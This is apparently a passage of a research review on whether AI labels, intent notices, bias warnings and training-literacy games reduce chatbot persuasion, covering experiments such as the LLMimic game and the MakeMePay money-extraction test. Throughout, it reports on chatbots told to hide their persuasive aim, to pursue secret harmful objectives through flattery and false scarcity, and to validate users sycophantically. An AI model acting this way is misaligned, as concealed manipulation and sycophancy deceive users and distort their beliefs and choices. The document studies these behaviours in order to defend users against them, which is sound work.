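In 1994, the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model to explain how people cope with advertising and sales talk. They distinguished knowledge of the topic, of the persuader, and of the usual aims and tactics of persuasion. A driver talking with a chatbot about the city-centre charge might know something about traffic, about the company behind the chatbot, and about how campaigns pick the figures that suit them.

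People who know about persuasion can recognise an attempt to influence them, which can change how they interpret the persuader's behaviour. A friendly question about a driver's commute seems like interest until the driver learns that a campaign set up the conversation. Then it looks like a tactic, and the driver has a reason to resist.

Under this model, then, a notice naming the source should weaken persuasion less than one naming the intent. A reader told "You are talking to an AI" learns what the persuader is, but not whether anyone wants to change their mind. Drawing on earlier research on sponsored posts, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) add in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* that disclosing an intent matters mainly when people hadn't already noticed it.

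A warning that halves persuasion may be working as it should, because even a perfectly rational person shouldn't ignore a persuader completely after being warned. In the earlier example of a campaign's trial, the driver's estimate of the chance that the charge would work rose from 30% to 50% after a favourable result, because the driver knew that a useless charge would pass three times in seven. A driver who believed that it would pass only one time in seven should go up to 75%. A notice giving the true odds therefore cuts the shift from 45 percentage points to 20. Some shift remains because the result still carries some information.

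### Labels that name the source

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite two earlier studies in which naming the source had little effect. Gallegos and colleagues (2026) found that labelling written messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Boissin and colleagues (2025) studied conversations in which a language model argued against conspiracy theories, and found that the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human. If people discounted arguments because they came from an AI, the model should have been more persuasive when people thought it was human.

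Rauchfleisch and Jungherr then tested a label in live conversations with 1,500 UK adults, in the week before Article 50 took effect. Each participant rated one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted for two to six turns with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers took the policies from the 19-model study by Hackenburg and colleagues, favouring those on which people had readily changed their views. They also gave the chatbot that study's most effective instruction, which was to persuade with facts and evidence and to keep its goal hidden.

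One group saw no notice. A second saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, then a banner throughout the chat. A third group's card also said that the chatbot's goal was to change their opinion. It named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted the chatbot's instructions, and said the chatbot had been told not to reveal its aim.

| What participants saw | Participants | Average change in attitude (points) |
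|---|---|---|
| No notice | 509 | 12.6 |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

After adjustment for starting attitudes, the label group differed from the first group by 0.06 points. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect larger than about two points in either direction. The label also didn't make the chatbot seem colder or more manipulative.

Of the participants who saw the label, 98% remembered it, but they already knew they were talking to an AI. When the researchers asked everyone whom they had talked to, 98% of the group without a label said an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of that group falsely remembered seeing an AI label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suspect that people recognized the chatbot by its polished, information-rich replies. If so, the style that post-training produces let people tell they were talking to an AI even without a label.

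This result applies to people who open a chat window. Readers could learn more from a label on a social media post or a news picture, where they may not know that an AI was involved.

### Naming the aim

The notice about the chatbot's aim and instructions cut the change in attitudes by about half. The researchers estimated a reduction on all 60 policies, though their method pulls each estimate towards the average, which makes consistent results across policies more likely. Only 79% of those who saw the notice remembered it correctly. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers estimated a reduction of about 8.6 points among people who took in the notice.

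The reduction of one half is also approximate because some of the change in each group may be ordinary drift between the two ratings. Every group talked with a persuasive chatbot, so there was no comparison group to measure that drift. If drift accounted for two points in every group, persuasion fell from 10.6 points to 4.3, or by 59%.

People might also have reported less change because they didn't want to look easily led, but the transcripts suggest this wasn't the only reason. Among those who saw the notice, 15.5% used an openly disagreeing phrase such as "not convinced" in the chat, compared with 7.1% of those who saw no notice. They also reported looking for flaws in the arguments more often and wrote slightly more messages, but were not noticeably angrier. This is consistent with people examining the arguments rather than taking offence. However, the researchers measured counterarguing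 after the final attitude rating, so they can't show that it caused the resistance.

This result complicates the dispute over whether style or information persuades people. The chatbot's server received no data on which notice a participant had seen, and the chatbot's messages were about equally long in all three groups. People therefore read much the same claims in much the same style, yet their views shifted half as much when they knew the chatbot's purpose. Information may still change minds, but its effect depends on why readers think they are being given it.

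The experiment can't show which part of the notice worked. Learning of the aim might have been enough by itself, or participants might have reacted mainly to the order to conceal it. Even without the notice, participants leaned towards saying the chatbot had tried to persuade them, averaging 4.6 on a seven-point scale. The notice raised that average by only about 0.6 points. Perhaps it mattered that participants learned of the aim before the first argument rather than working it out along the way.

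Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the EU's rules on political advertising as a model for disclosure. Those rules require political adverts to carry a label and the sponsor's name, and advertisers who use personal data to choose their audience must explain how. The rules don't cover chatbots. Extending them would mean relying on campaigns to report honestly about themselves, so the researchers want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They also warn that the notice may become less effective once people have seen it many times.

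An intent notice also needs an intent to describe. If the driver asks an ordinary chatbot whether the charge is a good idea, no campaign has told it which side to take, but its training may still make its answer lean one way or towards whatever the driver seems to think. A card that accurately quoted the chatbot's instructions could leave out this effect of training.

### General warnings about persuasion

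In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short warning before their conversation. It said that language models can sound confident and persuasive without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side. It did not describe any particular chatbot's instructions.

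In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about housing. In the second, 1,216 talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty. The model argued against the participant's starting view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle. The warning reduced attitude change by 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 points in the second, though the second estimate falls just short of statistical significance.

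Orchinik and Rand pooled the results and conclude that warnings cut attitude change by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. They reached this figure by converting each comparison to a percentage and averaging the percentages. When they averaged in points instead, warnings reduced attitude change by 2.06 points, about a quarter of the 8.42 points that people moved on average without a warning.

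The two methods can give different results when some topics move people much more than others. Suppose a warning cuts a 4-point shift and a 20-point shift by two points each. The average percentage reduction is 30%, but the warning has removed only 17% of the total movement. The 8.42-point figure is also very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.5 to 16. The experiments clearly show that the warning reduced persuasion, but it is less certain that it did so by half.

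In the second experiment, a third group also learned which side the chatbot would take. This made no detectable difference. When a chatbot argues against someone's view, its side is usually clear from its first message, so the extra sentence may only have given people that information slightly earlier.

The warning didn't significantly reduce trust in generative AI. Trust fell by an estimated 0.8 points out of 100, with a plausible range from a fall of about 2.4 points to a small rise. People seem to have become more guarded in this conversation without losing much trust in generative AI overall. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

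### Claims of political bias

Politicians and campaigners already issue their own warnings about AI. Donald Trump has called AI "woke", and some left-wing organisers have urged people to cancel ChatGPT because of AI executives' political donations. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested how such claims affect a chatbot's ability to persuade.

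The 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT tried to persuade them of the economists' position over three rounds of conversation. Beforehand, one group read no message. A second read that AI systems may show bias despite their designers' efforts and that people should treat them as helpful tools rather than final authorities. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A fourth read the third group's message along with facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the party they opposed (Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans).

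| What participants read | Fall in agreement with the rejected belief (0 to 4 scale) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, with facts about Altman and a photograph | 0.86 |

The longer message cut persuasion by 28%, with a plausible range of 16 to 40%, and the shorter one cut it by 23%. Among people who saw no message, 34.4% dropped the belief altogether or switched to the economists' view, compared with 22.1% of those who read the longer message. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans and didn't depend on how strongly people identified with their party.

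The notice about bias in general had no detectable effect. Orchinik and Rand's similar general warning did work, but it mentioned motives and manipulation, while this notice described a fault that developers try to correct. The studies also differed in their topics and in how they measured opinions, so the wording may not explain the different results.

The transcripts showed that people who had read the longer message wrote more and argued more, and were no more dismissive, although DiGiuseppe and Robison had expected that people might use the claim of bias as an excuse to stop listening. As in the British experiment with the intent notice, people who had a reason to resist kept talking and argued back.

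### Notices during the conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that tags messages during a conversation if they use manipulative tactics, such as flattery or false scarcity. When a user opens a tag, the interface highlights the relevant words, which a warning at the start of the conversation can't do, and explains the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. The interface also keeps a summary of the whole conversation.

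In the study, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Those who had the interface moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those who didn't. They also saw the advice as more biased and the chatbot as less ethical and less reliable.

This is the largest reduction in any of these experiments, partly because the people who designed the notices had also given the chatbot its secret aim. A tool that monitored an ordinary commercial chatbot would have to infer whether the chatbot had a secret aim at all, and might flag honest encouragement as flattery. The notices described both the tactics and the motive, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can protect themselves if they learn only the tactics.

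An early trial with 12 people supports the idea that a notice has to tell people something they haven't already noticed. The first version of the chatbot was so pushy that participants spotted the manipulation themselves and saw little reason to open the explanations. Smith and colleagues made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment. They also dropped a side panel that listed every tactic, because people found it overwhelming and mostly ignored it.

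In *AI Watchdog* (2026), about 150 participants in five groups used a chatbot with dark patterns, which are design tricks that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. Notices that appeared at the moment of manipulation made people less likely to go along with the chatbot, but didn't measurably increase how often they flagged the manipulation or how aware of it they said they had been. This raises doubt about whether such notices work as the persuasion knowledge model describes, in which people resist because they recognise what is happening. However, with only about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest rise in awareness.

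### Warnings about sycophancy

Some legislators want chatbots to carry warnings about social and psychological harm, especially for young users. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a label protects people from a chatbot that takes their side. They used the live-chat design from an earlier experiment, in which users became less willing to apologise after a chatbot affirmed them. The 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns. This time, all of them talked with a version of GPT-4o that treated their behaviour as justified.

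One group saw no banner. The other three saw a banner that stayed above the chat. For one of these groups, it said only that the chatbot was an AI. For another, it warned that the chatbot might agree with users and validate them "even when you are wrong". For the last group, the banner gave the same warning and added that this behavior has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

As in the political experiment, the plain AI label had no measurable effect. The two sycophancy warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their ratings of its objectivity and their willingness to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw these warnings were about as sure that they had been in the right, and about as unwilling to make amends, as people who saw no banner.

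The paper's title is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter. For three of the four comparisons between a sycophancy warning and no label, the margin of error extends beyond that threshold, so the warnings could have had a small protective effect, though a large one is very unlikely.

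The experiment also had no group with a balanced chatbot, and participants rated their own conduct only after the chat. It therefore can't show how much the chatbot influenced those ratings, or how much of that influence a warning could have undone. The earlier study can't show this either, because it also had no neutral group.

Neither warning made people feel less understood, validated or cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may influence people through these feelings, which a factual notice doesn't change. Another experiment suggests that the influence comes from the content instead. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. If that holds for personal disputes, a label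 could make the chatbot somewhat less appealing without reducing its influence, since the user still hears only one side.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated the problem with an ideally rational user in place of a person. PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* reports that an agreeable chatbot could lead such a user into confident false beliefs, and that warning the user didn't fully solve the problem. The trial example gives some idea why, because the warned driver discounted the favourable result correctly and still moved 20 points. The simulation shows what can happen under its assumptions, but it doesn't show how often this happens to people.

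### Advice from an interested party

When someone asks a chatbot which phone to buy or where to invest, the company behind it may earn money from the answer. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives but no instructions about tactics steered people towards harmful financial decisions. Telling people about the company's financial interest seems like the obvious remedy.

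Earlier research on disclosure is less encouraging. According to Smith and colleagues' summary, people who learn of an adviser's bias may still give the advice too much weight, feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust, or recognise the manipulation and go along with it anyway. For example, a customer who hears about a commission may feel that turning down the recommendation amounts to an accusation. That pressure may be weaker with a chatbot, because most users don't think it has feelings to hurt.

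A disclosure of this kind also leaves out how large the bias is. Suppose a chatbot predicts that a fund will return 8% a year and adds that the chatbot's owner earns a fee from every sale. The investor now has reason to think 8% is too high, but can't tell whether a better estimate would be 7% or 3%. The driver who distrusts an argument for the charge can keep their original opinion, but an investor who started without one may still have no number other than the 8%.

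### Why some warnings fail

| Notice | What the chatbot was doing | Effect on its influence |
|---|---|---|
| AI label (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Arguing for a policy | None detected |
| Aim and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Arguing for a policy | Cut by about half |
| General warning about motives (Orchinik and Rand) | Mostly arguing against the user's view | Cut by a quarter to a half |
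| Bias in general (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Arguing against the user's view | None detected |
| Bias towards the other party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Arguing against the user's view | Cut by 23 to 28% |
| Tactics and hidden incentives (Smith and colleagues) | Steering the user towards a hidden aim | Cut by 78% |
| Sycophancy warning (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Taking the user's side | None detected |

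In the sycophancy study, unlike most of the others, the chatbot agreed with the user. When a chatbot argues against a user's opinion, the user can distrust it and keep that opinion, which is easy and pleasant. But if it tells someone they were right in a quarrel, distrusting it returns them to what they thought before they asked. If they already believed they were right, the warning gives them no reason to change their mind. They would need to hear the other person's side, which none of the banners included.

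A study by Marvel and Ju (2026), cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, is also consistent with this explanation. Warnings failed to stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident about politics, so the failure isn't confined to personal quarrels. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assigned positions regardless of what participants thought, so many participants must have agreed with the chatbot from the start, and the intent notice still halved persuasion. The researchers checked whether initial support changed the notice's effect on anger and counterarguing, and found no sign that it did. They don't report the same check for attitude change, which would be more useful here.

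The AI labels probably didn't weaken persuasion because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. The sycophancy warnings didn't weaken it either, even though they must have given people some new information, since they lowered trust in the chatbot. New information may therefore be necessary for a notice to weaken persuasion, but it isn't enough on its own.

Older research on biased advisers suggests that warnings might also work on opinions but fail on choices. The chatbot experiments don't divide that way. The notices in *AI Watchdog* changed what people did, and the housing measure used by Orchinik and Rand included a choice of which charity should receive $100. The sycophancy study measured how people judged themselves and whether they intended to apologise, not their political opinions or actual behaviour. No experiment here tested the same warning separately on an opinion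 and on a choice that followed from it.

Intent explains more of the pattern. Most of the notices that worked mentioned someone's wish to influence the user, whereas those that failed described what the chatbot was or a fault it had. A sycophancy warning describes a habit, which people may not see as an attempt to persuade them. The message about party bias is a partial exception because it called the slant inadvertent, though readers may have suspected a motive when they saw Altman with a politician they disliked. This explanation is post hoc. Researchers could test it by describing the same flattery to one group as an unfortunate habit and to another as a company's way of keeping customers.

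### The cost to accurate persuasion

A warning that makes people resist false claims may make them resist true ones too. The party-bias experiment is the clearest evidence of this, because DiGiuseppe and Robison told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' consensus and not to make up evidence. The warning messages helped people keep beliefs that most experts think are wrong. They contained only true statements and real photographs, but Altman's donations have no bearing on whether tax cuts pay for themselves. The longer message also slightly reduced people's trust in AI chatbots in general and made them less willing to let a chatbot challenge their opinions again.

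The general warning tested by Orchinik and Rand may have the same drawback. They studied contested political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and say that the warning's effect on helpful persuasion, or on factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories, still needs testing. Overall trust in AI stayed about the same, but people could still have become less willing to follow a good argument in the conversation that carried the warning.

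Intent notices could hurt honest campaigns too. Participants who saw the notice found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a government might want to use chatbots to explain a policy or correct a rumour. If it announced its purpose, it would persuade fewer people and might damage its reputation, while a campaign that hid its purpose would avoid both problems.

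To find out whether a warning helps, researchers need to test it with both an accurate chatbot and a misleading one. Suppose each chatbot shifts opinions by ten points without a warning. If the warning cuts both shifts to five points, it has made people more sceptical but no better at telling the two chatbots apart. If it cuts the accurate chatbot's shift to nine points and the misleading one's to three, it has made people more discerning.

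## Does understanding how models are trained protect people?

Education could protect people for longer than a warning, which has to appear every time someone opens a chat and which people may stop noticing. People who understand that raters' choices shape how a chatbot sounds might discount its confident tone in any conversation, even without a warning. Sceptics reply that this knowledge does little while someone is reading an answer, because fluent text can still feel true to a person who knows why it is fluent.

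### What the knowledge could change

Suppose the driver asks a chatbot whether the city-centre charge would cut traffic, and thinks there is a 50% chance that its answer will be right. The chatbot's answer sounds confident. If the driver believes that chatbots sound this confident in 90% of their right answers and 30% of their wrong ones, the tone should raise the driver's estimate to 75%. If the driver then learns that raters reward confidence whether or not an answer is right, and concludes that chatbots sound this confident in 90% of their wrong answers too, the estimate should stay at 50%, because the tone carries no information.

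People can make adjustments like this. The participants in *Reversing the Truth Effect* came to distrust statements that were easy to process, but they learned to do so through practice rather than from an explanation of the principle.

Knowing about raters would help the driver much less in judging the chatbot's claims. The driver still wouldn't know whether the charge would cut traffic by 15%, or what the chatbot left out. If chatbots persuade mostly through the information they give, a driver who ignored the polished style completely would still be open to most of the chatbot's influence.

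Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, makes the sceptical case from a teacher's point of view. He cites cognitive psychology research that found that teaching people about their biases doesn't reliably change their behaviour. He also draws on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961. McGuire argued that people build resistance to persuasion by meeting a weakened attack on their views and working out how to answer it, much as a vaccine prepares the body for disease. This worked better than giving people more reasons for what they already believed. Komissarov therefore expects a student whom a chatbot has fooled with an invented fact to be more resistant than one who has only heard that chatbots invent facts.

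The best evidence for this approach comes from work on online misinformation. In the game *Bad News*, players write misleading content themselves, and Komissarov reports that this builds stronger resistance than passive exposure does. He acknowledges that nobody has tested his extension of the theory to chatbots, and his own evidence is informal observation of his students.

In the video experiment by Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, learning how a model predicts words did little to change how often people agreed with an AI system. This gives the sceptics some support, but the lesson didn't cover raters or rewards.

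### Playing the part of a model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* tested a fuller and more active lesson. Researchers at Northeastern University built LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which the player takes the role of a language model in training. In December 2025, they recruited US adults online and randomly assigned them to play the game or watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI. The final sample had 141 players and 133 viewers.

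The game has nine tasks, three for each stage of training. In the pretraining stage, players choose the next word from a few options labeled with probabilities, and a displayed measure of their error falls when they choose correctly. Later tasks in this stage show how a model can pick up gender stereotypes and manipulative language from its training text.

In the supervised fine-tuning stage, players imitate example answers. One example suggests that people once considered New York a capital of the United States. The "correct" answer to the next question, about the country's capital, is then New York, which shows how a flawed example can teach a model something false. In another task, players choose a persuasive message about losing weight.

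In the RLHF stage, players see a request, two answers and a reward model's ranking of them. Their reward goes up when they pick the higher-ranked answer. In one task, the higher-ranked answer refuses a harmful request. In the other two, someone wants help with a decision, and the game shows how emotional appeals and personalised messages can earn a higher ranking. Because the ranking is on the screen, players see RLHF from the model's side and don't have to judge the answers as a rater would.

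Afterwards, each participant talked with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children. Another had instructions to manipulate the participant into handing over money for no particular cause. Participants in these two conversations had an imaginary $100 to spend. The third chatbot helped participants book a hotel in New York and steered them towards certain hotels. The table shows how many people paid or picked a hotel the chatbot promoted.

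| Chatbot's aim | After the history video | After LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 75.9% (41 of 54) | 69.2% (36 of 52) |
| Money for no stated cause | 32.4% (11 of 34) | 26.2% (11 of 42) |
| Hotel booking | 60.0% (27 of 45) | 44.7% (21 of 47) |
| All three | 59.4% (79 of 133) | 48.2% (68 of 141) |

The chatbots persuaded 79 of the 133 participants who watched the video and 68 of the 141 who played the LLMimic game, so the share persuaded fell by 11 percentage points, or about a fifth. The odds of persuasion, which are the number of people who went along with the chatbot divided by the number who didn't, fell by 36%. After adjusting for the type of chatbot and for participants' education, trust in AI and experience with AI and persuasion, the researchers found that LLMimic lowered the odds by 42%. Both percentages are larger than the fall in the share persuaded because they compare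 odds.

### How firm the result is

The effect is barely statistically significant (p = .045). The plausible reduction in odds ranges from 1% to 66%, so the game might have done almost nothing or a great deal. In a simple comparison of the two overall percentages, the margin of error is about 12 points, slightly more than the difference. In a separate analysis in the same paper, the total effect had a p-value of .053. The effect was in the same direction with all three chatbots but wasn't significant for any of them alone. Someone should repeat the experiment with more people before teachers or companies rely on it.

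The money was also imaginary, as participants knew, so they lost nothing by refusing. People who had just finished a lesson on how AI persuades may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The conversation came shortly after the lesson and the researchers didn't follow up, so nobody knows whether the effect would last a week.

The results also exclude 195 of the 469 people who started the study, because they dropped out or failed attention checks. If the game and the video put off different kinds of people, the comparison would be unfair. However, the remaining groups looked similar on everything the researchers had measured beforehand, including education and trust in AI.

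Even if the effect is real, it may not come from knowing how models are trained. Four of the nine tasks dealt with persuasion or manipulation, so the game may have worked as a warning. Orchinik and Rand's short warning didn't mention training, but still made a chatbot less persuasive. To separate the two explanations, researchers could teach one group only about training and another only about persuasion.

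The game's listed learning goals also leave out raters' preference for long, formatted or confident answers. To test directly whether knowledge protects people from being swayed by polish, researchers could teach them about this preference, then show them the same claims in polished and plain versions. If the lesson worked, the polished version would no longer be more persuasive than the plain one, though the claims themselves could still change minds as much as before.

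### Literacy that didn't explain the effect

The researchers expected the game to work by improving AI literacy or reducing trust. They measured literacy with ten statements that participants rated from 1 to 7, for a total between 10 and 70. LLMimic players averaged 55.2 and video viewers 51.4. The largest difference was on the statement "I can explain how AI is trained and modeled from tons of data", which players rated 5.5 on average and viewers 4.4. Players were not significantly more confident that they could notice or prevent AI's influence on their own decisions.

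A mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through something in between, in this case literacy:

indirect effect = a × b

- a is the effect of the game on literacy, 0.271.
- b is the association between literacy and persuasion among people who had the same lesson, −0.036.

The product is −0.010 and the total effect is −0.138, so literacy accounts for about 7% of the effect. That share could easily be due to chance. Trust explained none of the effect, because it fell by similar amounts in both groups.

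The game may have worked by making people more alert for the next few minutes, regardless of what they had learned about training. But the literacy scale measures what people think they know, which can differ greatly from what they do know. Players did better than viewers on a two-question quiz about the limits and persuasive abilities of language models, though the researchers didn't use the quiz in this analysis. A longer test of what people understood about each stage might have explained more of the effect.

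### Resistance or discernment

LLMimic seems to have made people less willing to go along with both the manipulative chatbot and the charity's. The researchers acknowledge this as a possible limitation, since a good lesson would help people refuse a swindler without putting them off a worthwhile cause.

The amounts people gave are more encouraging. Among those who donated to the charity, LLMimic players gave an average of $71.81 and viewers $62.54. Among those who paid the manipulative chatbot, players gave $43.18 and viewers $60.82. Counting the people who gave nothing, the charity received about $50 per player and $47 per viewer, while the manipulative chatbot received about $11 per player and $20 per viewer. We would expect this pattern if playing LLMimic made people more discerning, but only 11 people in each group paid the manipulative chatbot, so the difference could easily be chance.

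The researchers also cite ratings of the hotel chatbot, which LLMimic players judged more truthful than viewers did (6.17 against 5.31 out of 7). However, the "truthfulness" score measured whether participants felt they had enough information to decide, and people can feel that way even when a chatbot misleads them.

It is also unclear whether the hotel chatbot was ethical, as the researchers describe it. Its instructions were to promote particular hotels and encourage people to go over their budget for them. An AI model labelled 15% of the chatbot's sentences as appeals to scarcity, such as mentions of how few rooms were left. Persuasion fell most in this scenario, and that fall may have been good for the customers.

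### Real people and simulated ones

The request for money comes from MakeMePay, OpenAI's test of manipulation. In the original, one AI model tries to get money from another model, which plays a person with $100. According to *Train Yourself as an LLM*, OpenAI reported success rates of up to 57%, while the chatbot in the new experiment got money from 32.4% of the people who had watched the history video.

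The second figure comes from only 34 people, so its plausible range is about 19 to 49%. That is still below 57%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But the two tests differed in other ways. The researchers told their participants to be careful and not to give the money away easily. The persuading models may also have differed, and the paper names its own as GPT-4o in the main text but GPT-4.1 in the appendix.

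The gap adds to doubts about experiments with simulated listeners, such as the courtroom study by Wei and colleagues. But one small comparison doesn't show that such listeners are always easier to persuade, and on other tasks they might be harder.

### Who is easier to persuade

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes research that Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington presented in July 2025. It suggests that chatbots have less influence on people who are more familiar with how AI models work. Fisher thinks the reason might be that these people know chatbots make mistakes.

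Tully and colleagues (2025) found that people with lower AI literacy tended to be more receptive to AI. People can want to use a chatbot without believing what it says, but chatbots have few chances to persuade people who rarely use them.

People's trust in language models may matter more than their knowledge of how the models are trained. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations with one of four models. Each person discussed climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation, keeping the same topic every week. After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their views. Trust in language models was the strongest predictor of a larger reported change.

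People with a higher need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy thinking hard, also reported larger changes. This may be because they pay more attention to arguments and some of the arguments are good, which would fit the view that chatbots persuade through information. Agreeable and extraverted people also reported more change.

The study's title is stronger than these results support. Participants rated how much they felt a conversation had changed them, and a trusting person might report more influence than a suspicious one after the same change. Carrillo and colleagues treat the rating as a sense of having been influenced rather than a measure of lasting change. Most participants stayed close to their original level of conviction. The study also provides little evidence about knowledge of training, because it measured AI literacy with a yes-or-no question about whether people were already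 familiar with models like ChatGPT.

The LLMimic data don't clearly fit either pattern. Neither trust in AI nor self-rated AI expertise clearly predicted who would go along with the chatbot. Unexpectedly, people who often negotiated, sold things or promoted ideas at work were easier to persuade, with the odds rising by about 22% for each step on a seven-point scale. Practice at persuading others evidently doesn't guarantee resistance, though the result could also mean that people in sales are more sociable or more comfortable with paying.

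Correlations like these can't show whether teaching people about AI would protect them, because people who know about AI differ from others in many ways. Suppose a chatbot persuades 30% of university graduates and 50% of everyone else, regardless of what they know about training. Suppose also that graduates make up 80% of the people who understand training and 40% of those who don't. The chatbot will then persuade 34% of the people who understand training and 42% of the rest, so knowledge will appear to protect people even though it has no effect.

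Reverse causation is also possible. People who already distrust chatbots may read about their faults, and people may come to trust a chatbot more after it changes their minds. In the Italian study, participants rated their trust before every conversation, so later ratings could partly reflect how earlier conversations had gone. Random assignment avoids these problems, so the LLMimic experiment is more informative despite its borderline result.

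### Courses on persuasion

Another approach is to teach people how AI persuades instead of how developers train it. Markus, Baumann and Pfister (2025), in *The impact of persuasion literacy training on anthropomorphization, privacy, and self-determined interactions*, tested two short online courses about voice assistants such as Alexa. Sessions lasted about 25 minutes. One course, taken by 36 students, covered why people respond to technology as if it were human, and the other, taken by 34, covered how to recognise and resist persuasion. In one exercise, a voice assistant recommends a particular cough medicine and then asks more about the user's health, and students have to work out what it might gain from the answers.

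Students rated themselves from 1 to 5 before and after the course.

| Self-rating | Course on human-like technology | Course on recognising persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of how assistants persuade | 3.47 to 3.93 | 3.37 to 4.08 |
| Awareness that assistants try to persuade or sell | 2.75 to 3.21 | 2.98 to 3.73 |
| Trust in assistants with personal data | 2.29 to 1.96 | 2.35 to 1.92 |
| Ability to recognise persuasion | 3.31 to 3.08 (could be chance) | 3.00 to 3.44 |
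| Ability to avoid being influenced | 3.42 to 3.00 | 3.62 to 3.35 (could be chance) |

Awareness rose in both courses, but students didn't feel better able to avoid being influenced. After the course on human-like technology, they felt less able to. Markus and colleagues suggest that the students had realised how hard it is to resist an influence they don't notice. That realisation could help students who overestimate their own judgement, but it might also discourage students from trying to resist. The study can't show which happened.

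The study had no comparison group that took a different course or no course. Students answered the same questions twice within half an hour, and after a lesson on how voice assistants persuade people, they could easily guess which answers should go up. The study measured awareness and not behaviour, because nobody tried to persuade the students of anything.

The researchers suggest measuring behaviour with a test based on an earlier experiment, in which people told a chatbot more about themselves after it had shared personal details of its own. If students who had taken the course still shared more when a chatbot did this, the course would have taught them to describe the tactic without helping them resist it.
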